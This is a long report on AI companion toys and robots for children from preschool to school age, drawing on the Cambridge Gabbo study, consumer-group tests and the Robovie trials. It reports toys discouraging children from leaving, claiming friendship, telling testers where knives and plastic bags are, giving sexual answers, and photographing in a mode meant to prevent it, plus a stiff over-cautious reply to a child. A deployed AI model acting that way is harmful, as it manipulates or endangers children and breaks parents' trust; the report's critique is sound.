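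Imaginary friends also keep secrets well. An eight-year-old boy in Mashhad told his friend things he told nobody else, because "I'm the only one who can see him". An AI companion usually sends what the child says to a company's computers, and a parent may be able to read it. One advantage is that a parent could find out when a child is frightened. A seven-year-old girl in the same study cried in her room and talked to her imaginary friend when her parents argued, afraid they would stop liking each other. The friend could comfort her but could not alert an adult.

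Finally, an imaginary friend has no interests apart from the child's. Nobody earns money when the child plays with it for longer, and some children in Mashhad said that they watched less television and used the tablet less because of theirs. With an AI companion, a company may profit from the extra time. Pilyoung Kim, who directs the Center for Brain, AI and Child, gave Axios the example of an AI that claims to understand a child better than the child's brother does. If an imaginary friend made that claim, the child would have invented it and could answer back, as the girl in Mashhad did.

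### Leaving the story to the child

An AI companion could come closer to an imaginary friend if it arrived without a name, a history or favorite things, and let the child make them up. It would take whatever part the child gave it, even a subordinate one. A seven-year-old in Mashhad liked to give her imaginary friend lessons, and a companion could play a slow and curious pupil for a child like her. It would misbehave only when the story called for it. When the child tired of a character, the companion would stop playing it and not bring it up again. It would also stay quiet most of the time and keep the stories on the device.

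Suppose a five-year-old tells an AI companion about an imaginary friend like one described in Taylor and Mottweiler's interviews, a house ghost named George. A talkative companion might put on a ghostly voice and play George, and the child would then have to share the job of inventing him. A better companion would ask, "What does George think about that?" and wait for the child to answer.

One objection is that a stuffed rabbit already does most of this, and the more a companion leaves to the child, the less there is for the AI to do. But one Chinese participant in the survey by Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues described a rabbit doll that always listened, and the participant's only complaint was that it couldn't respond. Some children may feel the same, and an occasional question from an AI toy might keep a story going that would otherwise have stopped.

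None of the studies above compared an AI companion with an imaginary friend or tested a companion of this kind, so the case for it rests on what children do with friends they invent themselves. To test it fairly, researchers could give some families a talking toy with no character, others the same toy with a ready-made character, and the rest an ordinary stuffed animal. After several months, they could observe how much of the pretending each child did and ask the children to describe a best friend, as Davis, Meins and Fernyhough did.

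For children of about three to seven, the evidence supports a companion that treats an imaginary friend as belonging to the child. It can ask about the friend, but it should not speak for the friend or offer to replace them. It can play a part the child gives it, and then answer truthfully when the child steps out of the game to ask whether it is real. With an older child or a teenager, an invisible friend is not by itself a reason for the companion to alert a parent, but it becomes one if the friend keeps frightening the child at night.

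## Ages three to six: what happens in play with a talking toy

A child who gives an imaginary friend a present decides what is in it and whether the friend likes it, but a child who gives one to a talking toy has to wait for an answer. In spring 2025, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy. They published their observations in March 2026, in the first report of the AI in the Early Years project. According to *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys*, nobody had previously observed a group of children and their parents with an AI toy that was already on sale.

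### Fourteen children and Gabbo

Gabbo, made by Curio, looks like a blue Game Boy with legs. It has no screen, and an OpenAI language model generates what it says.

Goodacre and Gibson had little earlier work to build on. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* describes a search of four databases that produced 346 results, of which only seven were studies of AI toys for children aged five and under. These studies dealt with teaching children about AI, toy design and user experience, and contained almost nothing about effects on development. All seven were published between 2019 and 2022 (Spichak, 2026, *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*), so they are a poor guide to toys that use modern chatbots.

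The Childhood Trust, a London charity for children in poverty, commissioned the project, which focused on disadvantaged areas. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how the researchers surveyed early years educators, then held focus groups and workshops with nursery staff and others in the field, including 19 leaders of children's charities. They filmed the play sessions at London children's centres. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, and had the child draw to help the conversation.

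The adults disagreed more about what the toy was for than about whether to have one. Most parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." In *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, which reports the survey and discussions, the educators accepted that a toy might play a part in language learning but rejected social roles for it, including friendship. They also worried that any benefit would go to families who could afford the toy. Nearly half of those surveyed did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children.

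Most of the children liked Gabbo. They hugged it, kissed it and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support* (Restin, 2026) describes how five-year-old Charlotte got it to join an imaginary spaceship race. Gabbo proposed a countdown and said "Three", Charlotte said "Two, one", and Gabbo finished with "Blast off!" Other children did not enjoy playing with Gabbo and complained that it misunderstood them. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the researchers' paper on the play sessions, adds that the children wanted to bring other people into the game and were curious about what the toy could perceive.

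Goodacre warned that the hugs and declarations might simply reflect the children's vivid imaginations. The study cannot settle this, because the children had no ordinary soft toy for comparison, and many three-year-olds tell ordinary soft toys that they love them. Fourteen children are also too few to show how often anything happens. The films are still valuable because they show exactly where a conversation between a small child and a machine breaks down.

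### "I love you", "I'm sad" and a present

Charlotte, aged five, cuddled Gabbo and said she loved it. The toy replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines ..." and asked how she would like to proceed. Restin blames the language model's filter for child-appropriate content. The filter kept the toy from declaring love in return, which was probably right. But the warning was worded like a website's terms of use, and all Charlotte could have learned from its tone was that she had done something wrong.

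Gibson called this "overcompensation". In Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, she suggests that the toy could call the remark sweet, explain that it is just a toy and a bot, add "I don't have feelings like you do", and offer a hug. She would want to test the wording with families first. The phrase "like you do" may need work, because it could suggest to a child that the toy has feelings of some other kind. The reply is also long for a three-year-old. Still, it says something true, as Gabbo's reply did, and it also accepts the child's affection.

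In the next exchange, three-year-old Joshua said, "I'm sad." Gabbo apparently heard "you're sad" and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." Then it asked what they should talk about next. The reassurance makes sense as an answer to a child who thinks the toy is sad, but moving on so quickly would be a poor response even if Joshua had said "you're sad". When a three-year-old says "sad", it hardly matters who the child means. The toy should ask, "Are you sad?", and if the child says yes, it should send the child to an adult. Asking needlessly would take a few seconds. Goodacre fears that a child who tells the toy instead of an adult will get comfort from neither.

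Evie, also three, handed Gabbo an imaginary present. "I can't open the present," it said, and changed the subject. Gabbo's reply partly accepted the game, since it treated the present as real. But in pretend play each partner has to accept what the other offers and add something, and Gabbo added nothing. "A present! What's inside?" would have kept the game going and left the inventing to Evie. It would not have been a lie either, because Evie had made up the present herself.

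Evie also tried to put Gabbo to bed, but it told her that it never got tired and was always ready for more fun. This looks like the same failure of imagination, but it may matter more, because putting a toy to bed is how a three-year-old ends a game, and Gabbo's answer overrode that. By contrast, QRIO, the robot in the San Diego nursery, was already lying down when the toddlers tucked it in.

The replies below suggest how a companion could handle the same moments at two ages. Like Gibson's, they need trying out with real children.

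| What the child does | Reply at 3 | Reply at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I love you" | "Thank you! You can hug me." | "Thank you! I'm a toy, so I can't love people, but you can hug me." |
| Says "I'm sad" | "You're sad. Let's tell your grown-up." | "That sounds hard. Who could you tell about it? Let's find them." |
| Gives it an imaginary present | "A present! What's inside?" | "It's very heavy! What could it be?" |
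| Puts it to bed | "Night-night," then silence | "Night-night," then silence |

### Faults that better software will mend

Ordinary engineering problems caused much of the children's frustration. Gabbo's microphone was off while it spoke, so it missed whatever a child said over it, which spoiled a counting game. It treated a one-second pause as the end of a sentence and cut children off. It also confused parents' voices with children's, so a parent who joined in made the game worse. Newer speech systems can listen while they talk, and better models should recognize "I'm sad" correctly and respond appropriately to a pretend present. Findings about all these problems in 2025 software will quickly become outdated.

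R.J. Cross, who directs work on online life at the American consumer group PIRG, distinguishes such faults from the problems that arise "when the tech gets too good", such as a toy telling a child it will be their best friend. A more capable model would make this more convincing. According to an opinion piece at Common Dreams, a more empathic toy could displace more human company. Radesky had a similar worry about Aristotle.

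A toy's claims of friendship are easier to remove than its mishearing. With existing technology, a maker could instruct the model not to call itself a friend and test whether it obeyed. The obstacle is commercial. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Toys*, some companies market their toys as always available but limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a family whose child has grown attached feels pressure to pay. But the same organization's poll found that only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, while 56% did not. Most wanted one for learning, so investors might object more than customers if a company dropped the talk of friendship.

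Preschoolers want a toy to play parts, which creates a harder design problem. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) observes that a temporary role in a game can be difficult to keep separate from a broader role as companion. A toy playing the patient in a child's pretend hospital can say, "Thank you, doctor, my leg feels better," because the claim is part of the game and ends with it. If the toy says "I missed you yesterday" outside a game, the child has no reason to take it as pretend. A designer could therefore let the toy claim any feeling the child's story gives it, but none outside the story.

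### What consumer groups found

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the results of tests on seven chatbot toys that PIRG's education fund ran for its November 2026 report, in its second year of testing such toys. Two of them, a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous things. The panda listed ten places to look for knives, and the bunny suggested where plastic bags might be and added, "Let's try checking those spots."

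The sexual answers drew the headlines, but few four-year-olds would ask the questions that produced them. A four-year-old might easily ask where the plastic bags are. The answer would be harmless if a chatbot gave it to an adult, and a filter that looks only for obscene or violent words would let it through, so the toy needs to take account of who is asking.

Both toys' filters became less reliable as a conversation went on, a problem that short tests will miss. One likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so the maker's instructions become a smaller share of the text it uses. A companion meant to last for years should therefore start a new conversation each session, with its rules restated, rather than continue a single endless one.

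A maker can fix the problem. In 2025 PIRG found that FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma would discuss sex at length, and FoloToy suspended sales for a time. In 2026 Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. Alilo also promised a rigorous review after the 2025 tests, but its bunny failed again. One toy from Curio and one from Ropet listened to nearby conversation whenever they were on, and the Ropet toy took photographs even in a mode that was supposed to prevent it.

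Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged. On November 23, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. They had counted over 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

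Jacobs reports that in PIRG's 2025 tests, every AI toy called itself the user's friend, buddy or companion, and some toys expressed disappointment when a tester tried to stop playing. According to PIRG's own summary, quoted by FlowingData (2025), two of the toys "at times discouraged us from leaving". Preschoolers find this hard to resist because they are learning to notice when a playmate is upset and to do something about it. If a toy acts hurt when a child goes to lunch, the child may keep playing out of kindness.

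Common Sense Media's testers found the same eagerness. When they told toys "I think you're my best friend," the toys agreed, with replies such as "I really look forward to our chats," according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). When testers said they were hurt or scared, some toys suggested a trusted adult, some treated the remark as part of a game, and some did not respond. Parental alerts described as "real-time" arrived late, transcripts left out words without explanation, and Common Sense Media found no safeguards against attachment or dependency. The toys did best at simple requests for a joke, a song or the noise a lion makes.

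Adults carried out all these tests, so the Cambridge films are better evidence of what a toy says to a child in ordinary play.

### What preschoolers think they are talking to

Common Sense Media says that children aged five and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people, but Grindal thinks most preschoolers can. The disagreement is partly about what "telling apart" means, since a child may know that Gabbo is not a person and still believe that it gets lonely.

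In *What Are You Talking To?* (2020), Ying Xu and Mark Warschauer asked three- to six-year-olds about voice assistants. Some children gave the assistant properties of both living things and objects, or said it was neither. This is a reasonable answer, since a voice assistant talks and reports the weather but has no mouth. Asking "Is it alive?" is therefore a poor way to find out what a child believes, because a child who says no may still think the device has feelings.

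Children's understanding of robots differs with age even within these years. For *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal asked children what was inside a robot. Five-year-olds chose mechanical parts, while three-year-olds were unsure whether a robot had machinery or an animal's insides. A three-year-old who hears a companion say "I'm a robot" therefore may not understand that it is a machine, though its maker might assume so.

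Older children investigate talking toys deliberately. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) summarizes research in which children probed commercial AI toys to find out who the toys were and what they could do. When an answer did not fit, some children then tested or provoked the toy. The University of Washington ran one such study with eight children aged 6 to 11 and three Curio toys. The younger children in Cambridge were curious too, but a three-year-old has fewer ways to check an answer.

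### When they believe a machine over a person

The advocacy group Fairplay warns in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that small children may come to trust AI the way they trust caregivers. Psychologists have a standard test for part of this claim. A child watches an informant name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. The informant then names an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter records whether the child accepts the name.

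In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant* (2024), Xiaoqian Li and Quin Yow tested whether 120 children aged three to five in Singapore trusted a robot as much as a person. Each child saw one or the other. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. Older children were equally wary of a robot and a person who had made mistakes, but younger children trusted the mistaken person more than the mistaken robot.

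Baumann and colleagues showed children a robot that named things correctly and a person who named them incorrectly. Five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot, while three-year-olds had no clear preference. The result was the same when the researchers replaced the humanoid robot with one that looked like a small truck, so a friendly face does not explain it.

Those five-year-olds had good reason to prefer the robot, since the person kept making mistakes. *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), a study of 111 children aged three to six by Rebecca Stower, Arvid Kappas and Kristyn Sommer, included a comparison in which the robot and the person had both been reliable. The children still tended to favor the robot.

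These experiments show that by age five children keep track of who has been right, not that they believe whatever a machine tells them. That is sensible, but it makes a modern companion more persuasive than the toys of a few years ago, because the companion will be right about dinosaurs, colors and animal noises nearly every time. A child who has checked its answers on those subjects has no way of knowing that its answers about why a friend was mean or whether a berry is safe to eat are guesses. Common Sense Media found toys that gave wrong answers in the same confident voice as right ones. The adults in the experiments were strangers, and the questions were about the names of things. No child had to choose between a machine and their own mother, or decide whom to trust on a matter of comfort, so Fairplay's fear about caregivers remains untested.

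### Stories and words

The best evidence of benefit comes from machines that did much less than Gabbo. Xu and colleagues programmed a smart speaker to read a story aloud, stop to ask questions about it, and respond to the child's answers. When an adult does this, teachers call it dialogic reading, a well-established way to build language. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (2022), they randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from the speaker or from a person, with or without the questions. The questions improved comprehension whether the speaker or the person asked them. Children who were asked questions also talked more about the story and less about other things.

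In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (2021), 90 children of the same ages discussed a story with the speaker or with an adult. They understood the story equally well either way. With the speaker they pronounced their answers more clearly, perhaps because they expected it to mishear. With the adult they said more, used more varied words and kept closer to the topic, and the gap widened when a question demanded more thought. The speaker is therefore as good as a person for helping a child follow a story, but a person is better for getting the child to talk.

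Both experiments measured what happened around a single story, so they cannot show that a child who hears a story from a machine every night will have a larger vocabulary at six. The speaker's task was also easy, because its makers knew the story, had prepared the questions and could anticipate most of what a child would say. Pretend play is harder to anticipate, which may be why Gabbo could manage a countdown but not a pretend present. The speaker did not need to be a child's friend to get these results. The Cambridge educators had made the same distinction without an experiment, accepting a toy that helps with language and rejecting one that offers friendship.

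Software can also help adults play with children. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* cites a system that lets parents create interactive stories to read with their child, and research in which AI gave parents ideas that made them more playful with their preschoolers. Both approaches keep the richer conversation that Xu's group saw between children and adults.

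### A companion from three to six

For these ages, the evidence supports using a companion as a storyteller and a modest playmate, with an adult nearby. Goodacre and Gibson recommend keeping the toy in a shared room and advise parents to play too, so that they can talk with the child about what it says. A companion could make this easier by recognizing a second voice and giving that person a part in the game. For example, it could ask, "Can Daddy be the dragon?" That would help the children who wanted to include others more than anything Gabbo did.

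When the child is three, the toy should speak in short sentences and join in the child's own games. It should not rely on explaining what it is, because few three-year-olds will understand, and an adult has to supply the judgment the child lacks. When the child is five, the toy can say plainly that it is a toy and does not have feelings, and it can begin to admit when it doesn't know something. Hearing "I don't know. Who could we ask?" is useful for a five-year-old who is used to the toy being right. The toy should always refer questions about berries, medicines, matches or plastic bags to a grown-up, however innocent they sound.

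At either age, the toy should let the child leave the conversation. Common Sense Media still advises against all such toys for children under six. The simplest test for a family that wants one anyway is to tell the toy in the shop that it is bedtime and see whether it stops talking.

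## School age: how children's bonds with robots form, fade and differ by age

A child of six or seven spends much of the day among classmates, so a robot in a school has to compete with recess for the child's attention. In the early 2000s, Takayuki Kanda, Hiroshi Ishiguro and their colleagues put a robot called Robovie into two Japanese elementary schools, for two weeks in one and two months in the other. Few studies of children and robots last even that long. *Long-term interactions with social robots*, by Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, reviewed 120 "long-term" studies published between 2003 and 2023, and included any in which the same people met a robot for more than three sessions. Ahtinen and Kaipainen ran a four-month study, described in *Learning and Teaching Experiences with a Persuasive Social Robot in Primary School* (2020), and noted that long studies in real settings were still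 rare.

### Two weeks in a school corridor

Robovie is a humanoid robot on wheels, with arms, a moving head and touch sensors. In the schools, it worked without an operator, choosing from scripted behaviors such as shaking hands, hugging and playing rock-paper-scissors. It could say about 300 sentences and recognize about 50 words.

Kanda and Ishiguro (2005) describe both trials in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Robot Companions*. In the first, two Robovies stood in a corridor for nine school days and spoke English to interest the pupils in the language. First-graders and sixth-graders could play with them at recess, and each child wore a name tag that the robots could read by radio. On the first day, children pushed one another to get to the front and shouted at the robots. The crowd thinned over the following days, though someone was nearly always there. Interest dropped sharply in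 the second week, and by the end the robots were alone for about half of each session.

The 109 sixth-graders also took a listening test of six phrases the robots used, such as "Let's play together." Their scores rose by less than ten percentage points. Among all the pupils, those who spent more time with a robot in the second week, after the novelty had gone, improved more, while time spent in the first week made no difference. The robots also seemed to have more influence on children who already knew some English or were interested in it. The robots may have taught the children who kept coming, or the keenest pupils may have been more likely both to keep coming and to learn.

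### Two months, and secrets for those who stayed

For the second trial, the team put one Robovie in a classroom of 37 fifth-graders, aged 10 and 11. The children could play with it for half an hour after lunch, on 32 days over two months. This time the software had three features meant to hold their interest. *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School* (Kanda, Sato and colleagues, 2007) presents these as principles for designing a lasting relationship.

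The robot called children by name. It showed a newcomer at most ten of its behaviors and gradually added more, up to 100 for a child who had played with it for more than three hours, so that it seemed to be learning. It also told children personal things about itself once they had spent enough time with it. It told a child that it liked chattering after two hours, that it didn't like the cold after three, and that it liked the class teacher after seven. It mentioned that it liked the Hanshin Tigers, a baseball team, only after nine hours, the equivalent of 18 full lunch recesses.

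In the first two weeks, someone was always with the robot. From the third week to the seventh, about ten children came each day, and the number slowly fell. More came when it rained, because children who usually played outside stayed in. In the last two weeks, after the teacher announced that the robot would be leaving, more children came again, but many only watched.

Kanda and colleagues concluded that Robovie had kept interacting with many of the children for two months and seemed to have become friends with them. The effect of the rain suggests that some of the class turned to it as a friend when they couldn't go out. The trial also can't show that the three features kept the children interested, because it differed from the first trial in several other ways, including the setting and the number of children per robot. There was also no comparison class that had a Robovie without the features.

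The designers had meant the secrets as a reward for time with the robot, but the children also shared them with each other. The secrets became a craze in the fourth week. When the robot wouldn't tell one child anything, a classmate who had already heard a secret passed it on. Before long the children were writing a list of the secrets on the blackboard.

A company could easily copy this system, and it would probably be less innocent when used with one child alone at home. With no classmate to reveal the secret, the child could hear it only by spending another hour with the companion.

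A later, more ambitious trial began in February 2013, when a Robovie joined 119 fifth-graders at another Japanese school for an experiment planned to last 14 months, according to DOGObooks' *OMG*. Even 14 months is less than a quarter of the time between a child's sixth and eleventh birthdays.

### The robot in the closet

The school trials recorded how often children came, but not what they thought Robovie was. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) asked 90 children this question at the University of Washington, 30 each at the ages of 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie. A hidden operator controlled it, partly so that every child would have almost the same experience.

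Robovie shook the child's hand, talked about the coral in an aquarium and asked for help moving a ball that was in its way. It complimented the child's shoes but got the color wrong. After a round of I Spy it asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one. In the next round the child gave the clues and Robovie was supposed to guess, but a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it anymore.

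Robovie objected that this wasn't fair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie answered that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it by the arm to the closet, Robovie said it was scared of being alone in the dark. The first experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

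| Share of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie could be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| They could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| They might go to Robovie for comfort if sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It was unfair to end Robovie's turn, as Robovie complained | 90% | 100% | 73% |
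| Robovie should receive pay for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% |

The 9- and 12-year-olds gave similar answers, and the 15-year-olds were more skeptical, though not on every question. Many fewer 15-year-olds thought that Robovie had feelings, but about as many as at age 9 said they might go to it for comfort, and 77% said they might like to spend time with it if they were lonely.

Kahn and colleagues write that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a being with a mind, a social life and some moral standing. This seems slightly overstated. When the researchers grouped the children by their overall pattern of answers, only 12 of the thirty 15-year-olds fell into the two groups that rated Robovie highly as both a mind and a social partner, compared with 45 of the 60 younger children.

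Even the younger children did not treat Robovie as a person. Across all ages, 54% said putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. Only 14% said nobody could own it. When the interviewer asked whether it was a living being, 38% wouldn't choose between yes and no. One child said, "He's like, he's half living, half not."

The children may only have been playing along, but Kahn and colleagues doubt it, because the children mostly kept to their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. They also cite a study in which Rachel Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they were pretending. The children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog, but not about a robot dinosaur.

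A bigger problem is that the children had just heard Robovie say that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared, while an adult treated it rudely. There was no comparison group in which Robovie went into the closet quietly, so the experiment shows only how children see a robot that claims to have feelings. They might credit a robot that made no such claims with much less. Products on sale in 2026, such as Miko 3, make similar claims, so the results are still relevant to them.

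Near the end of the interview, the experimenter mentioned another child who thought that a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie. Of the 90 children, 81% said that this child was wrong. They were mistaken in 2012, but a child who said today that no person was controlling a talking toy would usually be right.

All the children remembered Robovie's mistake about the shoes, but 58% had not corrected the robot at the time. The most common reason was that they wanted to be polite or found the situation awkward, and one child didn't want to "embarrass him". School-age children may therefore leave a companion's errors uncorrected out of politeness. A companion could make it easier to object by sometimes asking, "Did I get that right?"

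### What makes a child feel close to a robot

*Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019) reviewed 86 studies of children with humanlike robots, most of which included children aged 6 to 12. The review examined what made children trust a robot and what made them feel close to it, in the sense of a connection that might grow into friendship.

Responsiveness had the clearest effect. Children tended to feel closer to a robot that reacted appropriately to them, and to trust it more. They also tended to feel closer to one that expressed emotion. Self-disclosure, in which the robot tells the child gradually more personal things about itself, also seemed to help, but less consistently.

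Children also felt closer to a robot that seemed younger and less able than they were. This is useful when the child is supposed to teach the robot. It could also tempt a company to make a companion seem helpless, since children may find it hard to put away a robot they think needs them.

The effects of age were mixed. Children aged 6 to 12 were more critical of a robot's behavior than younger children, and in three studies 8-year-olds enjoyed themselves more than 12-year-olds. But van Straten and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on closeness or trust, so parents can't assume that a child will outgrow a robot by a particular age.

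In the studies that compared robots with other company, children had more fun playing with a friend than with a robot, and more fun with a robot than alone. They felt closer to robots than to objects, but not as close as they felt to people.

The evidence is thin. Half of the studies had 27 children or fewer, and most observed them only once. In 53 of the 86 studies, a hidden person controlled the robot at least part of the time, as with QRIO in the San Diego nursery, so some of the responsiveness that children liked came from a person. Researchers also often measured closeness or trust with a single question, as van Straten et al. (2020) point out. A child who ticks "yes" to friendship after one pleasant meeting may only mean that they enjoyed it.

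*Children's acceptance of social robots* (2019), a review of 34 articles, found that children generally accept these robots readily. In an article from the University of Amsterdam (2021), Caroline van Straten suggests that, because of this acceptance, researchers could ask how little a robot needs for a child to see it as a potential friend, and whether such relationships are desirable at all, instead of trying to make robots ever more humanlike.

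### When the robot is plainly a machine

Many of the personal details that robots share are untrue, such as Robovie's claimed dislike of the cold. A companion that admits this might be less charming, which would give its maker a commercial reason not to disclose it.

People can know that something is a machine and still be fond of it. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier study of online forums for owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, in which 75% of members described AIBO as a piece of technology, but 59% also described it as a social being. One owner had bought the dog out of fascination with the technology but now thought of it as part of the family. The forum members were presumably adults, though, and had chosen to join a forum about their robot.

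In an experiment published in 2020, Van Straten, Peter, Kühne and a colleague tested how honesty about a robot's limits affects children. They had 144 children aged eight and nine talk with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The children who learned that Nao lacked human psychological abilities, such as emotions and self-consciousness, saw it as less humanlike and trusted it less than the others did, but felt just as close to it.

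This is mostly good news for companies, because being honest about the robot did not make the children like it less. Parents may find it less reassuring, since telling an eight-year-old that a companion has no feelings could make the child more careful about believing what it says but probably won't keep the child from becoming attached. The children met the robot only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lesson would last through months of friendly conversation.

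An honest companion can also disclose things about itself. When Robovie got the shoes wrong, it apologized and explained that it couldn't see colors well. A companion could likewise tell a child about its real limitations, such as "I can't hear well when the window is open," which gives the child something to help with.

### A robot that doesn't run out of things to say

Robovie is an older robot. In the schools it could only perform scripted behaviors, and in the closet experiment a human operator made many of its decisions. A robot with a modern language model can talk about whatever interests the child and needs no operator, so children are less likely to exhaust what it can do.

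By the second week, many children in the first school had grown bored with the robot and gone back to their usual games, which kept them from spending too much time with it even though no adult had set a limit. Designers can no longer rely on boredom to do this, so they have to build an end into each session.

In the newer University of Washington study, school-age children probed Curio's toys, much as fifth-graders had earlier probed Robovie. When the fifth-graders discovered that Robovie said "I can't see" if someone covered its eye, many tried it. School-age children still seem to treat a talking machine partly as a puzzle, which is a healthy attitude for a companion to encourage. But a study of eight children can't show how long that interest lasts.

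The Qrobot trial, which also looked at how autistic children got on with people, is a reason not to assume that children who talk more with a machine will become more interested in human company.

### Can a child practice friendship on a robot?

Companies and some researchers hope that children can rehearse social skills with a robot and then use them with each other. The children who met Robovie took turns, moved the ball and were tactful about its mistake, but this would count as practice only if they carried these habits over to other children.

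The first school trial tested whether one skill carried over. Pupils heard English phrases from a robot, then took a listening test without it. An equivalent test of friendship might count how often children joined games at recess before and after some of them spent a month with a robot. The observers wouldn't know which children had one. None of the Robovie studies did this, and the studies in van Straten and colleagues' review mostly measured how children felt about the robot instead.

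The best evidence that skills practiced with a robot carry over to people at this age is still the home trial by Scassellati and colleagues, in which autistic children became better at sharing attention with an adult when the robot was absent. The trial had no control group and did not measure whether the children got on better with classmates. The claim that children without autism can practice friendship on a robot remains unproven.

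Robots have been more successful at bringing children together. In the first school, first-graders had at least one friend with them for 63% of their time with the robot, and sixth-graders for 72%. *Interactive Humanoid Robots and Androids in Children's Lives* (Kanda, Nishio and colleagues, 2009) reported that a humanoid robot in an elementary school affected the children's friendships. This could happen because the robot gives children something new to gather around, without any child becoming better at making friends.

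Kanda and Ishiguro tried to use this to have Robovie identify which children were friends. If Aiko spent 60 minutes near the robot and Emi was there for 40 of them, Emi was present for two-thirds of Aiko's time. The software counted Emi as Aiko's friend if that share was above a set threshold. In the two-month trial, with a strict threshold, the software found about 10% of the friendships that children had reported in a questionnaire, and nearly 80% of its guesses were right. With a looser threshold, it found 30%, but only about 40% of its guesses were right. Random guesses would have been right 16% of the time. Kanda, Nabe and colleagues (2007) later used video from the trial to develop the method further in *Human friendship estimation model for communication robots*.

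A robot could use this information to ask one child to bring a particular friend over to play. However, Kanda and Ishiguro acknowledge that children whom others reject or ignore are much harder to identify. A child who always comes to the robot alone may have no friends, or friends who prefer soccer. The method therefore works best for children who already have company, and a teacher who watches the playground is likely to notice more about a lonely child.

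### Whether it should argue and lose

Kahn and colleagues ask parents to imagine a robot that looks after an eight-year-old every day after school. The child orders it to bring a glass of water, then to play cards, then to switch games. If it always obeys, they argue, the child may get used to being a master with a servant and miss the "tug and tussle" through which children learn fairness from each other. They suggest that a robot may need to push back, as Robovie did. But a robot that protests that its feelings are hurt is claiming feelings that, in their view, robots don't have and perhaps never can. They admit they have no easy answer.

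Robovie's protest suggests how a companion could ask for fair treatment, at least in games. Robovie first complained that it hadn't had enough guesses, and later that it felt hurt and scared. The first complaint depends only on the rules of the game, and 88% of the children agreed with it. A companion can honestly say, "We agreed to take turns, and it's my turn," without adding that it will be sad otherwise. School-age children are just beginning to expect a fair exchange from their friends, so this is a reasonable request.

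The companion should disagree about facts as well. If a nine-year-old insists that whales are fish, the companion can explain why they aren't and suggest looking it up together. It should not invent quarrels to seem more like a real child, because a disagreement with nothing at stake teaches little.

Software can beat almost any child at checkers, but it can also be set to lose. If children feel closer to a robot that is less capable than they are, a company has a reason to let them win every time. A child used to that may be a bad loser with classmates, although none of these studies tested this. It would be more honest for the robot to play at a level the child can sometimes beat and to be open about it, for example by saying, "I'm playing at level three. Do you want to try level four?" The child would then earn each win and get used to losing without being laughed at.

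### A companion from 6 to 11

For these ages, the evidence supports a companion that plays with children occasionally and makes it easy to include their friends. It can offer games that need three players, or a riddle to try on a friend the next day. It should tell jokes and stories as freely to a child who visits for five minutes as to one who stays for an hour, because rewarding longer visits would compete with playing with other children at recess.

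When a child is six or seven, the companion can explain in a sentence that it is a machine and has no feelings. It should repeat this when the subject comes up, since one explanation is unlikely to last. By the time the child is nine or ten, it can invite them to test its claims and catch its mistakes. At all these ages, it should stop playing after a set time, even if the child is still enjoying the game.

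When a child says that classmates wouldn't let them play, the companion should first ask what happened. It can then help the child choose one person to approach and offer to practice what to say. If the child is left out for several days, the companion should encourage them to tell a parent or teacher, who can find out what is going on and speak to the other children. Spending a rainy afternoon with the companion is fine for a child who has friends to play with when the weather clears, but one who also stays in with it on dry days may need an adult's help more than more time playing with the companion.

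## Adolescence: whether a companion replaces friends or leads to them

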